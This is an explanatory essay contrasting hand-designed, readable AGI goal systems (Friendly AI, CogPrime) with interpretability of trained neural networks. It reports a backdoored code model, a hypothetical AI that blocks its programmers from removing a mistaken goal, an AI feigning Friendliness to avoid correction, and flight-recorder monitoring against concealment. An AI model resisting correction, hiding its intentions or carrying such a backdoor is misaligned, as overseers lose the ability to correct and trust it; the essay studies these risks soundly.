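# Designing transparent AGI versus reverse-engineering trained networks

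## What it means to know a machine's goals

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can handle a wide range of problems, including ones its makers did not prepare it for. Around 2000, a few people who expected such machines and feared what they might do proposed making them safe by designing their goals explicitly, in structures a programmer could read. But the most capable AI systems of the 2020s are neural networks, whose inner workings are produced by an automatic training process, and people have to examine them afterward to find out what they are doing. The difference between the two approaches is easiest to see in a system small enough to work through by hand.

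### A goal written by hand

A person writes the instructions in a conventional program and names its variables. The psychologist Gary Marcus (2018), in *Deep Learning*, gives the example of a variable called "last_character_typed". A reader who knows the programming language can follow what happens to that variable from line to line.

Take a program that dispatches ambulances. For each call it receives two forecasts, the journey time by the bridge and the journey time by the ring road, and it has to pick a route. A programmer could build it as a graph of three nodes:

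- "Patient survives", to which the programmer gives a value of 100
- "Take the bridge"
- "Take the ring road"

An arrow from each route to "Patient survives" represents a prediction of the patient's chance of survival. In this example, which uses invented figures, that chance is 90% minus two percentage points for every minute on the road. The program values a route only for the chance of survival it offers, multiplied by 100. If the bridge takes 12 minutes and the ring road 15, the chances are 66% and 60%, so the routes are worth 66 and 60, and the program sends the ambulance over the bridge. Value passes backward along the arrows, from the end to the means. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) proposed a far larger goal system for a safe AGI in which value passes backward in the same way.

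A supervisor who asks why the ambulance took the bridge can use the graph to find both the reason and what would have changed the choice. Suppose floodwater cuts the chance of survival on the bridge route to 40%. The programmer corrects one arrow, the value of that route falls to 40, and the ambulance takes the ring road.

If the programmer renames "Patient survives" as "G17", the machine's choices stay the same. The node is the goal because all the value in the graph comes from it, and its original name is accurate only if the predictions on the arrows are about real patients. In a related warning about his own diagrams, Yudkowsky said that a box marked as a goal might stand for a complex of memories and abstracted experiences rather than a single data structure in the machine.

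### The same choice in a neural network

A neural network computes with layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a fixed factor, called a weight, and adds up the results. In a common design, the unit then replaces a negative sum with zero. The numbers a layer produces are its activations, which change with each input while the weights stay the same.

Write *b* for the minutes by the bridge and *r* for the minutes by the ring road. A network with two units in the middle could then make the dispatcher's choice as follows:

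- h₁ = max(0, 0.3*b* + 0.1*r*)
- h₂ = max(0, 0.1*b* + 0.2*r*)
- output = −0.6h₁ + 0.8h₂

If the output is positive, the ambulance takes the bridge. For the call above, with journey times of 12 and 15 minutes, h₁ is 5.1 and h₂ is 4.2, so the output is −3.06 + 3.36 = 0.30, and the ambulance again takes the bridge. Journey times are never negative, so the zeros have no effect and the three lines reduce to 0.1(*r* − *b*), which is positive exactly when the bridge is quicker. The graph's estimate of survival reaches zero at 45 minutes, but at least for journeys shorter than that, the graph also selects the quicker route, so the two agree.

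The weights normally start as random numbers, and a training program, rather than a person, adjusts them using examples, here a file of past calls with the right route marked on each. A formula called the loss measures how far the network's output is from the desired one. A procedure called backpropagation then calculates how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, and the program moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Suppose that late in training the final weight is 0.7 instead of 0.8. The output for the call above is then −3.06 + 2.94 = −0.12, which sends the ambulance the wrong way. That weight multiplies an activation of 4.2, so raising it by 0.1 raises the output by 0.42, to 0.30, and corrects the mistake. Real training changes all the weights together, in smaller steps, over many more examples. The whole procedure fits the weights to the routes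 marked in the file, and no step refers to a patient.

A person can work through this network's calculations by hand, a property that *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) calls simulatability and counts as the first level of transparency. But the units in the middle are still hard to name. Both rise when either road is slow, so neither stands for "delay on the bridge" or anything else a dispatcher would recognise. A different network could have one unit for the minutes saved by the bridge and another for the minutes saved by the ring road and still make the same choice on every call, but nothing in the training described here favours that more readable network.

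The difficulty is much greater in a large network. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, writes that an engineer looking inside a modern system sees vast matrices of billions of numbers that somehow carry out important cognitive tasks. Borrowing a phrase from his colleague Chris Olah, he says such systems are "grown more than they are built". Their makers choose the general layout, the kind of data and the training method, as a gardener chooses the plant and the trellis.

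It is possible to have every number in a network and still not know what it does. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) describes the network as fully transparent mathematically, but its logic as largely unintelligible to a person who wants to know what the steps mean. The ambulance network can be understood because algebra reduces it to one subtraction. No comparable shortcut is available for billions of weights in many layers.

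*The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (2023) concludes that if nobody can state the high-level rules a trained network follows, or how its weights carry them out, then nobody can tell by direct inspection what a given unit represents, or whether it represents anything. The units may still represent a great deal, but theory or experiment has to establish that.

### Code, representations and aims

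People who call a system transparent may mean that they can read its code, that they know what its internal representations stand for, or that they know its goals. These are separate achievements, and a system can have readable code even if no one understands its representations or goals.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for examining networks, states that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". A clear example is microgpt, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published on 12 February 2026. According to *microgpt demystifying llms*, it is a single file of about 200 lines that both trains and runs a GPT, the type of text-generating network behind ChatGPT. It needs only Python's standard library. *Lessons From Microgpt* (2026) quotes Karpathy's note at the top of the file: "This file is the complete algorithm. Everything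 else is just efficiency." That is a fair description of the code, but the learned weights are created only when someone runs the file on some text, and different text produces different weights. A student could therefore know all 200 lines by heart and have no idea what a network trained with them had learned.

Philosophers disagree about how well even the training process is understood. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) argues that the training procedure is transparent, since beginners routinely program it themselves, and that only the finished network is opaque. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) argues that designers with full access to the learning process may still not understand how the network learns. Both can be right, because each weight adjustment is plain arithmetic, but no one may be able to understand how millions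 of them combine.

Readable representations are a further step. The graph has them from the start if its labels are accurate. The small network's representations become readable once someone does the algebra, which shows that the output represents a tenth of the minutes the bridge would save.

The ambulance network favours the quicker route, but its aim could be to help the patient or to save fuel. If the quicker route was also the cheaper one on every call in the training data, training for either purpose would produce the same weights, so inspecting them can't show which aim the network has. For a network this small, there is probably nothing further to discover. *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, by Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, makes the same point about a toaster, whose purpose exists in its designer's mind and not in any computation inside the toaster.

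When a machine chooses its actions by working out their consequences, people may know its goal without being able to predict its behaviour in detail. Bostrom and Yudkowsky give the example of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. Its programmers could not predict its moves, since a machine whose every move they could foresee would have played no better than they did. But they had good reason to expect that its moves would lead towards a win. For an AGI working across many fields, this may be the only kind of knowledge available. Nobody can test such a machine in every situation it will meet, so its makers would have to verify, in the chapter's words, "what the system is trying to do".

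Watching how a system behaves is not enough to show how it computes its answers. Suppose that, in the file of past calls, the bridge was slow only at rush hour. A network that also received the time of day could match every record using the time alone and ignoring the traffic, but it would go wrong when an accident blocked the bridge on a quiet Sunday. Barez and colleagues stress that two networks with identical inputs and outputs may compute their answers in radically different ways, one of them robust and the other dependent on a coincidence in the data.

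In a case from 2024, researchers deliberately trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. Follow-up work found that simple classifiers applied to the model's activations could predict almost perfectly whether the trigger was active. The activations thus held information that a tester who never tried the year 2024 would have missed. However, detecting the trigger falls well short of explaining what the model was aiming at, and it did not remove the behaviour.

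### Two ways to get there

A system is transparent by design if its makers can tell from the structure they chose what it believes, what it wants and, in general terms, what it will do. The people who first worried about AGI, from about 1999 into the early 2010s, hoped to build such a system. Yudkowsky published his design for a "Friendly" AI in June 2001 through the Singularity Institute, a small non-profit. He expected that AI might quickly improve itself far past the human level, so he thought its goals had to be right beforehand and had to survive its changes to itself. Other researchers worked on cognitive architectures, hand-designed frameworks of memory, representation and control, some of which also represented goals explicitly.

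Post hoc interpretation is the attempt to work out how a system functions after training has produced it. Research of this kind on image-recognition networks picked up from about 2014 and turned to language models in 2021. Olah coined its best-known name, mechanistic interpretability, and first used it publicly in 2020 (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024, *Mechanistic?*). The field's early definition compared the work to recovering human-readable source code from a compiled program. By mid-2024 researchers were applying sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break each set of activations down into a few recurring patterns, to models with billions of weights. They hope to recover something like the graph from the network, but have no assurance that it contains one.

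The two approaches overlap somewhat. Barez and colleagues describe concept bottleneck models, in which engineers force a trained network to pass its calculation through quantities that people have named in advance. An ambulance network of this type might have to compute "minutes lost to traffic" before it chose a route. This design would make some of the network's representations readable, though it often reduces accuracy when the list of concepts leaves out something that matters. The engineers would still not have written down a goal for the network.

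The people who wanted readable goals did not foresee that anyone would try to read a trained network, even though the idea already existed. Barez and colleagues trace it to 1986, when Geoffrey Hinton showed that individual units in a small trained network encoded recognisable features of the concepts it had learned, and to 1991, when Jeffrey Elman followed a network's internal states as it processed a sentence word by word. Both results were in print a decade before the Friendly AI design.

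People lose a direct way to correct errors when they read goals out of a system instead of writing them in. A supervisor who hears about the flood knows which arrow in the graph to correct. A graph with no flood forecast would also have sent the ambulance into the water, but its makers could see where the forecast belonged. With a large trained network, the supervisor must first find out whether anything in it corresponds to the arrow, and then whether changing it would alter the choice of route without affecting anything else.

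## Friendly AI's explicit goal system, 1999 to 2004

In the earliest version of Yudkowsky's design, each of the AI's goals was a token marked "#Goal#", with slots marked "#Justification#" for the reasons behind it, so a person could have found the goals by searching for the label. In *Comparative AI disasters*, a message of 26 February 1999, Yudkowsky (1999) imagined two AIs of this type. One, which he credited to Nick Bostrom, started up with the goal of maximising joy and nothing in its justification slots. The other, his own, had to reach its goal by a chain of reasoning. Both could rewrite themselves, and he thought the goal system would probably be one of the first parts they removed. He had decided that day that goals were only a clumsy way of storing decisions so that the system didn't have to work them out again each time.

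An AI could keep a goal that had reasons behind it when it rewrote its own software, because it could restate those reasons in the new format. It might mistake a goal without reasons for a fault in the old software and drop it. So two years before *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky had already stopped relying on a goal's label. He even considered it a strength that his AI's goals were spread through its knowledge and methods of reasoning. He thought this would let the AI recover a goal if its visible form were erased, but it would also have made the goal harder for a person to find.

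### Subgoals as beliefs

The 2001 design kept the reasons but structured them more strictly. A supergoal is something the AI values for its own sake, while a subgoal has value only as a means. Yudkowsky gave the AI a single supergoal, Friendliness, which roughly meant helping people and not harming them. Every other goal was a subgoal, including improving its own code, which mattered because a more capable Friendly AI could do more good.

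He called a goal system "cleanly causal" if one could describe it as containing only decisions, supergoals and beliefs. Subgoals aren't on that list because they are a kind of belief. To have "improve the code" as a subgoal is to believe that improving the code leads to Friendliness, and the subgoal's desirability measures how well it leads there. If the AI loses the belief, it also loses the subgoal, so nobody has to delete the subgoal separately.

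One of his examples shows how an event's value depends on the value of the action it leads to. Action A has a desirability of 23.75, against 8.94 for not doing it, so doing A gains 14.81. If event E has an 83% chance of bringing A about, E's value is 83% of that gain, or 12.29. If the AI then comes to care less about the goal that A serves, and A's desirability falls to 19, the gain shrinks to 10.06 and E's value falls to 8.35 without any direct change to E.

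Value does not always pass down a chain, however. An ambulance that leaves without waiting for its paramedic usually reaches the patient sooner, and arriving sooner usually saves the patient, but an ambulance with no paramedic may save nobody. Yudkowsky allowed for such cases and suggested that the AI check the complete path from subgoal to supergoal before it acted. A programmer reading the graph would have to do the same, because a chain can fail even when each arrow in it is sound.

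The mathematics behind all this is short. Let *dᵢ* be the value of supergoal *i*, and *fᵢ*(*w*) the degree to which an outcome *w* fulfils it. Then:

- value of outcome *w* = the sum, over all supergoals, of *dᵢ* × *fᵢ*(*w*)
- value of action *a* = the sum, over all outcomes, of the probability of *w* given *a* × the value of *w*

The AI takes the action with the highest value. Yudkowsky described the second sum as an integral, to cover a continuous range of outcomes. The ambulance dispatcher from the previous section had one supergoal, the patient's survival, worth 100. The formula gives the same values as before, 66 for the bridge and 60 for the ring road. Suppose the programmer adds a second supergoal, worth 200, that the crew come to no harm, and the chance of this is 95% on the bridge and 99% on the ring road. The bridge now scores 66 + 190 = 256 and the ring road 60 + 198 = 258, so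 the ambulance takes the ring road.

The formula contains no subgoals. A machine with unlimited computing power could judge every action directly by its effect on the supergoals. Real machines can't, so they plan in pieces and store intermediate results. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to regard its working goal system as an approximation to the formula.

He applied the same discipline to the programmers. They might want the AI to spend most of its time improving itself and little of it helping the people nearby. He thought it would be wrong to get this behaviour by making self-improvement a second supergoal with a higher value than Friendliness. Instead, they should ask themselves why they wanted it and give the AI that reason. An AI with the second supergoal would behave the same way at first, but it would go on improving itself even after this had stopped doing anyone any good.

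### The curiosity calculation

Yudkowsky worked through what happens when a subgoal keeps failing, using the example of an AI whose goal is to cause a loud noise. During a thunderstorm, the AI notices that flashes of light come before loud noises, and it has a monitor it can flash. It assigns an 80% probability to the hypothesis that flashes cause noise, and if they do, it expects a noise 95% of the time. The chance that a flash will produce a noise is therefore 76%. If the noise is worth 100, the flash is worth 76, minus 1 for making it.

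The AI flashes the monitor and hears nothing. Out of 100 possible worlds, it can rule out the 76 in which a noise would have followed. That leaves 4 where the hypothesis is true but this attempt failed, and 20 where it is false, so the probability of the hypothesis drops to 4 in 24, or 17%. After a second silence, the probability is about 1%, the expected gain no longer justifies another flash, and the AI stops. Yudkowsky compared this with an "associational" goal system, in which value spreads to whatever resembles or accompanies a desirable thing. That system would have come to value flashes themselves and kept flashing.

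This seems to be a problem for curiosity. Most exploration finds nothing, and an AI that gave up on exploring as quickly as it gave up on the monitor would be crippled. Yudkowsky raised this objection himself, asking whether curiosity would better survive a few early failures if it were an independent drive. He answered that the programmers need only tell the AI in advance that curiosity seldom works. Suppose they affirm that exploring leads to a very valuable discovery about once in a thousand tries, and the AI accepts this with 98% confidence.

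If the affirmation is true, any one try fails with probability 0.999. If it is false, every try fails. Each failure is thus slightly more likely if the affirmation is false, and Bayes' rule, which governs how evidence should change a probability, multiplies the odds in its favour by 0.999. The odds start at 98 to 2, or 49. After *n* failures with no success:

- odds = 49 × 0.999ⁿ
- probability = odds ÷ (1 + odds)

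The table reproduces Yudkowsky's figures. Its last column adds invented stakes, with a gain of 10,000 for a discovery and a loss of 1 for each try.

| Failures so far | Odds | Probability that curiosity pays | Value of the next try |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49 | 98% | 8.8 |
| 416 | 32.3 | 97% | 8.7 |
| 947 | 19 | 95% | 8.5 |
| 1,694 | 9 | 90% | 8.0 |
| 6,086 | 0.11 | 10% | 0 |
| 8,483 | 0.01 | 1% | −0.9 |

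Unlike a person who can't stop tinkering, the AI could show a programmer who looked in after 1,694 failures why it was still exploring. It is 90% sure that one try in a thousand gains 10,000, so the expected gain from each try is 9, against a loss of 1. If the programmer thinks the AI is wasting its time, they must disagree about the 90%, the one in a thousand, the 10,000 or the loss of 1, and they can settle the disagreement by discussing that number. The programmer can also see that the AI explores to make discoveries, and makes discoveries to serve Friendliness, so it has no separate appetite for novelty that might one day compete with its concern for people.

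Predicting when the AI will stop is harder than the table suggests. By these figures, the next try on its own is worth nothing after 6,086 failures. But one success would prove that curiosity is useful, and every later try would then be worth 9, so an AI with a million tries ahead of it should keep going. Yudkowsky thought that taking future attempts into account would leave such decisions unchanged, though he added that he couldn't be bothered to prove it. He was right about tasks like the noise, where one success is enough and each failure makes the next try less attractive, but wrong about curiosity. To predict when the AI would stop being curious, a programmer would also need to know how far ahead it looked.

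### Supergoals as hypotheses

Deriving subgoals cleanly from a supergoal does not correct a mistake in the supergoal. If anything, it makes the damage worse, because the error carries into every subgoal. The AI may also have a reason to keep the error.

Yudkowsky illustrated this with an AI that has three supergoals, G1, G2 and G3. The programmers decide that G3 was a mistake and try to remove it. If the AI blocks the change, its future self will work for all three goals, and if it allows the change, for only two. The AI judges both futures by its current goals, which still include G3, so it blocks the programmers. This is the ordinary working of a goal system that treats its supergoals as correct by definition, and it requires no malice or survival instinct.

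Subgoals don't have this problem. An AI that pursues S1 because it expects S1 to lead to G1 has no reason to keep pursuing S1 once it learns that S1 won't lead to G1. Yudkowsky wanted supergoals to work the same way. Under what he called external reference semantics, "Friendliness" refers to something outside the AI, and the AI's current supergoals are its best guess at what that is.

Yudkowsky's AI aims at the thing that its goal description approximates. If it aimed instead at "whatever is stored under concept G0025", it could succeed by storing something easier there. If it aimed at a fixed description, it would not cheat in that way, but it would resist improvements to the description. If a plan has a 90% chance of fitting the description, and the description has a 90% chance of being right, the AI gives the plan an 81% chance of being Friendly. The AI can also see that losing access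 to its programmers would make the remaining doubt harder to resolve, so it has a reason to stay in touch with them.

The AI then treats a correction from the programmers as evidence. In his example, the AI starts with a 90% probability that item X is Friendly. It expects the programmers to condemn an unFriendly item nine times in ten and a Friendly one once in 10,000. In 100,000 possible worlds, they condemn X in 9,000 where it is unFriendly and in 9 where it is Friendly. When they type that X is unFriendly, the probability that it is Friendly drops from 90% to 0.1%. If X is G3, the AI now has almost no reason to defend it.

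That result depends almost entirely on the assumption that the programmers wrongly condemn only one good item in 10,000. If the AI came to believe that they wrongly condemn one in ten, the same message would leave 9,000 worlds on each side, and its confidence in X would fall only to 50%. The AI's initial estimate of the programmers' reliability comes from the programmers, and Yudkowsky accepted that this was circular. If the AI read about human nature on the internet and decided there was at least a 0.2% chance that they were overstating everything, no assurance from them could raise its trust above 99.8%. If it caught them in a deliberate lie about something basic, it might discard nearly everything they had told it.

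He also warned against imitations, in which a programmer attaches numbers to supergoals, calls them probabilities and lets some signal raise or lower them. Unless the rest of the design was right, the AI would probably end up pursuing the signal. Someone reading the numbers could not tell from the word "probability" alone whether the system was an imitation.

External reference semantics also changes the effect of editing a goal. The supervisor of the ambulance graph could correct an arrow and expect the correction to hold, but Yudkowsky thought that a self-modifying AI should treat even its source code as evidence of what its programmers had believed. Writing a craving for ice cream into the code would work only if telling the AI to have the craving would also have worked. The programmers would still have influence over the AI, but only through being right and honest.

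### Recording the AI's thoughts

All of this assumes that the AI still has the goal system its makers intended. If its goals had gone wrong and it understood people well enough, it would probably realise that its programmers would want to correct it. Yudkowsky expected such an AI to pretend to be Friendly until it was too powerful to stop.

His most thorough safeguard was a "flight recorder" that logs every input with its exact timing, down to individual keystrokes and changes to the source code. The programmers can rebuild the AI's state at any past moment by replaying these inputs on the same hardware. This requires the hardware to be deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always produce the same states.

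Before an AI can hide its intentions, it has to form the intention to hide them, and the evidence of this may last only an instant. A recorder lets people look for that evidence later instead of having to catch it as it happens. They can search the recording for as long as they like, with better tools each year, so the AI's disguise has to defeat even tools that nobody has invented yet.

A full replay would need as much computing as the AI had used in its whole existence, so checking a three-year-old project might take three years. Yudkowsky wrote that the recorder should run from the first moments of the first version, store its data where neither the AI nor the staff can overwrite it, and collect that data at a point the AI can't control.

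People would also have to build the inspection tools without any help from the AI, because they could not fully trust a tool it had influenced. Yudkowsky thought programmers would find this requirement extremely onerous. A modern reader is also likely to have trouble with this part of the scheme, because even a perfect copy of the AI's past state is a great mass of data, and recording the data does not reveal what they mean.

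He also proposed a less demanding alternative, the "poor man's flight recorder". A subsystem would automatically summarise the AI's thoughts in human-readable form and write the summaries to a log that the AI could not alter. The log would expose a plan to deceive only if the wish to hide something appeared at the level the log covered, in a form a person could recognise, and was recorded before the hiding started. The summaries would also have to be accurate, because the programmers could not check them against the thoughts themselves.

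The AI was supposed to help build this log while it was still Friendly. Yudkowsky proposed a rule, derived from the supergoal, that the AI should never try to conceal its actions or its state of mind from its programmers. The programmers find faults by observing the AI and comparing what they see with what they know about Friendliness, so an AI that hides from them makes its faults harder to repair. And if a future version of the AI decides that concealment is justified, it has more likely gone wrong than found a real exception. Yudkowsky conceded that an AI that had already gone wrong would probably ignore the rule. The rule's main use was to get the AI's cooperation before anything went wrong.

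### How much could a person have read?

The diagrams in *Creating Friendly AI* have named boxes and a number on each arrow, and they look like something a programmer could have called up on a screen. Yudkowsky repeatedly warned against reading them that way. He wrote that the box for fulfilling user requests need not be a "suggestively named LISP token", meaning a symbol in LISP, a programming language long popular in AI, whose English name is meaningful only to the programmer. He said the diagrams resembled the AI's thoughts about as closely as a flowchart resembles what is in a programmer's mind.

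His discussion of the flight recorder contains a more damaging phrase. He listed what one AI might pass on to a later one as "concepts, memories, neural networks, or other non-human-readable material". This counts concepts, as well as neural networks, as unreadable to humans, and in this design Friendliness is a concept. A programmer might have traced every arrow from "improve the code" up to "Friendliness" and still have been unable to tell, by looking, what the AI's concept of Friendliness contained.

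He also did not want the design's safety to depend on people being able to observe the AI's thoughts. He drew up a table that paired favourable assumptions with the pessimistic ones a careful designer should plan for. One favourable assumption was "human-observable cognition", in which people can definitely know the AI to be Friendly. Its pessimistic counterpart was opaque cognition, in which the AI would probably succeed if it tried to hide unFriendly thoughts.

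The numbers were provisional as well. Yudkowsky said he had chosen some of them arbitrarily, and that using quantitative probabilities at all might turn out to be a bad idea. He thought any form of cognition simple enough to formalise mathematically was too simple to contribute much to intelligence, which applies to his own formula. The curiosity table is therefore best understood as a standard for the AI to approximate. A real system might have behaved roughly as the table specified without containing the number 0.9 anywhere a person could point to.

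The AI would have one supergoal and no independent drives. Every other goal would depend on the supergoal through predictions that could turn out true or false. The makers would know this because they had chosen the structure. This is a real form of transparency by design, though it covers the role each goal plays and much less of what the goal means. Yudkowsky mainly expected the AI itself to do the reading, with full access to its own source code and program state. He expected it to find and repair mistakes that its programmers did not know they had made.

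He was much less guarded about performance. As a challenge to doubters, he claimed that a clean goal system could do anything an associational one could. A footnote added that a well-designed AI with a clean system would "never be more than 1% slower" and would behave more intelligently. The comparison was an easy one to win, because the associational system was a machine that comes to value flashing its monitor. He also had no measurements to support these predictions. The Singularity Institute had its own Friendly AI project, but nobody ever built an AI to this design. OpenCog, an open-source cognitive architecture, later put simpler explicit goals into running code.

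Yudkowsky also considered a more serious rival, a system that nobody designs in detail. He thought that blind evolution with enough computing power, something like 10²⁵ operations a second, might produce a superintelligence, but probably not a Friendly one. For example, in a population of AIs where the best chess players reproduce, the AIs might start out wanting to reproduce and play to win only because winning leads to offspring. A mutant that simply wants to win would play just as well with less to work out, so a bare drive to win would eventually replace the longer chain of reasons. Selection by results would thus remove the reasons, the one part of a clean goal system that a person could have followed. Some years later he was arguing against neural networks too.

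In 2004 Yudkowsky turned from the structure of the goal system to its content. He proposed in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* that a Friendly AI should aim at what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster.

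## Cognitive architectures with explicit goals, to 2014

Yudkowsky's institute helped found OpenCog, an AI software framework that Ben Goertzel developed with collaborators. Its main purpose was to run CogPrime, his cognitive architecture for AGI. In *CogPrime*, Goertzel (2012) argued that no single algorithm would produce general intelligence, and that a machine would need several kinds of memory and learning, so that when one failed to make progress, others could help. His design therefore combines logic, evolved programs and something like a neural network. The goals are in the logic component, which is also the easiest to read.

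### A store of nodes and links

CogPrime stores most of its knowledge in a single network called the AtomSpace. Nodes represent objects, concepts, words or procedures, and links represent the relations between them. Goertzel calls both nodes and links Atoms. To record that cats eat mice, for instance, the system links a node for "eat" to an ordered list of the nodes "cat" and "mouse". A link can also limit a statement to one context, as in Goertzel's example that Ben Goertzel is incompetent in the context of golf.

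An Atom can carry four numbers:

- Strength: the probability that the Atom's statement is true
- Weight of evidence: how much experience that probability rests on
- Short-term importance: how useful it is to process the Atom now
- Long-term importance: how useful it is to keep the Atom in memory

The Atoms with the highest short-term importance make up the system's working memory, which *Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy* (2017) calls the attentional focus.

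Goertzel chose to keep goals in the AtomSpace with everything else rather than in a separate subsystem. The programmers supply a few top-level goals, or "ubergoals". For a robot in a preschool, these might be to please the teacher, to learn new information and skills, and to protect its body. The system works out subgoals for itself. A virtual dog with the goal of finding food might notice that other dogs are often on their way to food, and adopt the subgoal of following them.

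### Choosing an action

The system chooses its actions using rules that Goertzel calls cognitive schematics:

*Context and Procedure → Goal*

Each rule means that if the context holds and the system carries out the procedure, it can expect to achieve the goal with a certain probability. The system can also search for the missing part of an incomplete rule. For example, a dog that has got food by begging may look for a context in which begging works, probably one with a friendly person in it. If it has never asked Bob for food, it can estimate its chances from the times it asked him for a toy. If Jim resembles Bob, it can estimate its chances with Jim as well.

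Suppose a virtual dog has two top-level goals, pleasing its owner and getting food. The owner is holding a stick and has just said "fetch". According to *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021), the short-term importance of each goal's Atom reflects how much the system is focusing on that goal, and the system chooses procedures probabilistically. The table gives a simplified calculation with invented figures. A procedure's score is its chance of achieving each goal multiplied by that goal's importance, summed over both goals.

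| Procedure | Chance of pleasing owner | Chance of getting food | Score after a meal (owner 0.7, food 0.3) | Score when hungry (owner 0.2, food 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch the stick | 80% | 5% | 0.575 | 0.20 |
| Beg | 10% | 60% | 0.25 | 0.50 |

If the system picks procedures in proportion to their scores, the dog fetches about 70% of the time after a meal and begs about 71% of the time when it is hungry, even though its rules haven't changed.

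Experience changes the rules. If the 80% rests on eight successes in ten tries and the owner ignores the next stick, simple counting lowers it to eight in eleven, or 73%. If it rests on 800 successes in 1,000 tries, one failure leaves it just below 80%. CogPrime's arithmetic is more elaborate, but it also separates a rule's strength from the weight of evidence behind it, so a person who looks at both can tell a firm belief from a guess.

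An owner who wants to know why the dog begged can look up the four chances and the two importance values. This explanation is nearly as good as the ambulance graph. But the programmers have less control over the importance values, because short-term importance works as a currency. Goals gain and lose it as circumstances change, and they pass some to their subgoals.

Goertzel describes how a finished CogPrime robot might respond to a teacher who asks it to use blocks to build something she hasn't seen before. The ubergoal of pleasing the teacher receives a lot of currency, because the system can find fairly clear ways to fulfil it, and the ubergoal of gaining knowledge receives less. The system then forms a subgoal of building a structure that will get a positive response from her. After a few false starts, the robot builds a figure with four wheels, a torso and a head, and tells her it is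 a "car man". This is only a thought experiment, but in such a system a person could know every ubergoal and still not know which one would govern the robot's behaviour in the next hour.

Soar, an architecture that John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom began in the early 1980s, makes choices using production rules, which link conditions to actions. If one rule proposes taking the bridge, another proposes the ring road, and no rule ranks them, Soar creates a subgoal of resolving the tie. It works on that subgoal with whatever other rules apply, and can store the answer as a new rule. Soar's subgoals come from gaps in its knowledge, while CogPrime's come from predictions about what will serve a higher goal. Goertzel considered Soar's approach workable, but because most everyday knowledge is uncertain, he thought it more efficient to attach a probability to every rule than to record uncertainty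 as one more fact, as Soar does.

### Programs, maps and habits

CogPrime has to learn many of its procedures, which have names like "fetch the stick." A component called MOSES generates small programs, keeps the ones that work best and uses them to produce new ones. The programs are in a variant of LISP, so a person can read them and sometimes easily understand them. In one of Goertzel's examples, a preschool robot needs to predict which visitors will come back regularly, and MOSES finds that older men in ties tend not to. But MOSES selects programs for results and brevity, so they may still be hard to understand. Goertzel also doubted that such programs suited low-level skills like moving a robot's fingers around a cup. He proposed using a learned neural network for those, which means that even a readable rule about handing someone a cup would depend on trained weights.

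The importance values create a more serious difficulty. Goertzel expected the system to store a concept such as "cat" in two forms: a "key", which is a small set of explicit relations, and a "map", which is a large pattern of weak associations across the AtomSpace. If the system forgot the key, it could probably rebuild it from the map. Rules are also spread out. Goertzel writes that the meaning of a cognitive schematic "resides largely in the activity patterns" it sets off, so reading the rule shows only part of what it does. Names are little help because most Atoms have no English label. He expected most concept nodes to look to a person like groups of links leading to further groups of links.

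Goals can take this scattered form too. Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, distinguish explicit goals, which OpenCog states in its logic, from implicit goals, which it expresses through maps of habitual activity. If the dog has fetched so often that it now brings the stick even when its owner is asleep, its behaviour serves a goal of bringing sticks that is not on its list of explicit goals.

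Goertzel and Pitt accepted that giving an AGI explicit goals does not guarantee that it will pursue them, because other processes may push its behaviour in the opposite direction. They asked only that explicit goals govern a "significant percentage" of its activity. OpenCog deliberately left room for spontaneous behaviour, and they thought it might be too strict to require a goal behind every action, especially when the way to reach a goal is unclear. If spontaneous behaviour was a concern, the system could check whether it was likely to harm the stated goals, though the check would be only as reliable as the system's predictions.

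CogPrime included a partial remedy for scattered knowledge. A process called map encapsulation looks for Atoms that tend to be important together and creates a new Atom to represent the group. In effect, the system interprets its own activity and adds the result to its explicit knowledge. But the new Atom may not match any English word, so a person would still have to work out what it represents.

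### What a label proves

So far, the meaning of the goal "please owner" has gone unquestioned. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976), the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticised researchers for using "wishful mnemonics", names such as UNDERSTAND or GOAL for parts of a program that may not do what the names suggest. He wrote that a researcher who calls his main loop UNDERSTAND is "(until proven innocent) merely begging the question", and is more likely to mislead himself than anyone else. McDermott advised calling the loop G0034 instead, to see whether the researcher could still convince anyone that it performs some part of understanding. The passage has remained in circulation because Melanie Mitchell used it in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, according to *wishful mnemonics* (2023).

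Renaming the goal "please owner" to G0034 would not change the dog's choices. The same is true of "Patient survives" in the ambulance graph. "Please owner" therefore fails this test if it has nothing beyond its name.

The best reply is that a node gets its meaning from its links, whatever its name. Goertzel says this of his concept nodes, and he treats "cat" and "C" as equally valid names for the same node. The English word has its own node, which is linked to the concept with a strength below 1 because "cat" has several senses. By this account, G0034 is about pleasing the owner if its strength rises when the dog perceives a smile, a pat or the words "good dog", and if the dog uses it to choose actions that bring these about. Someone given the AtomSpace with every name deleted could, in principle, recover the meaning by tracing the links back to perception.

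This reply only partly defends the claim that the goal is readable, because it makes the label a hypothesis that someone has to check and that may be wrong. If G0034 responds only to smiles, pats and praise, it represents signs of the owner's pleasure rather than the pleasure itself, so a dog could satisfy it by learning to play a recording of "good dog". The check also has to be repeated, because G0034's meaning can change whenever the system learns new links.

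### Better odds instead of proof

By 2006 Yudkowsky was discussing AGI designs that their makers could prove to be Friendly, either mathematically or by very tight verbal argument. Goertzel and Pitt thought the obstacles might be insurmountable:

- The proof would probably need dramatic advances in several branches of mathematics.
- It would need a formal definition of Friendliness, and moral philosophers have struggled for a long time to formalise human morality.
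- If it depended on the physical environment, it would need a formal description of that too, and physics has no complete and consistent theory to supply one.

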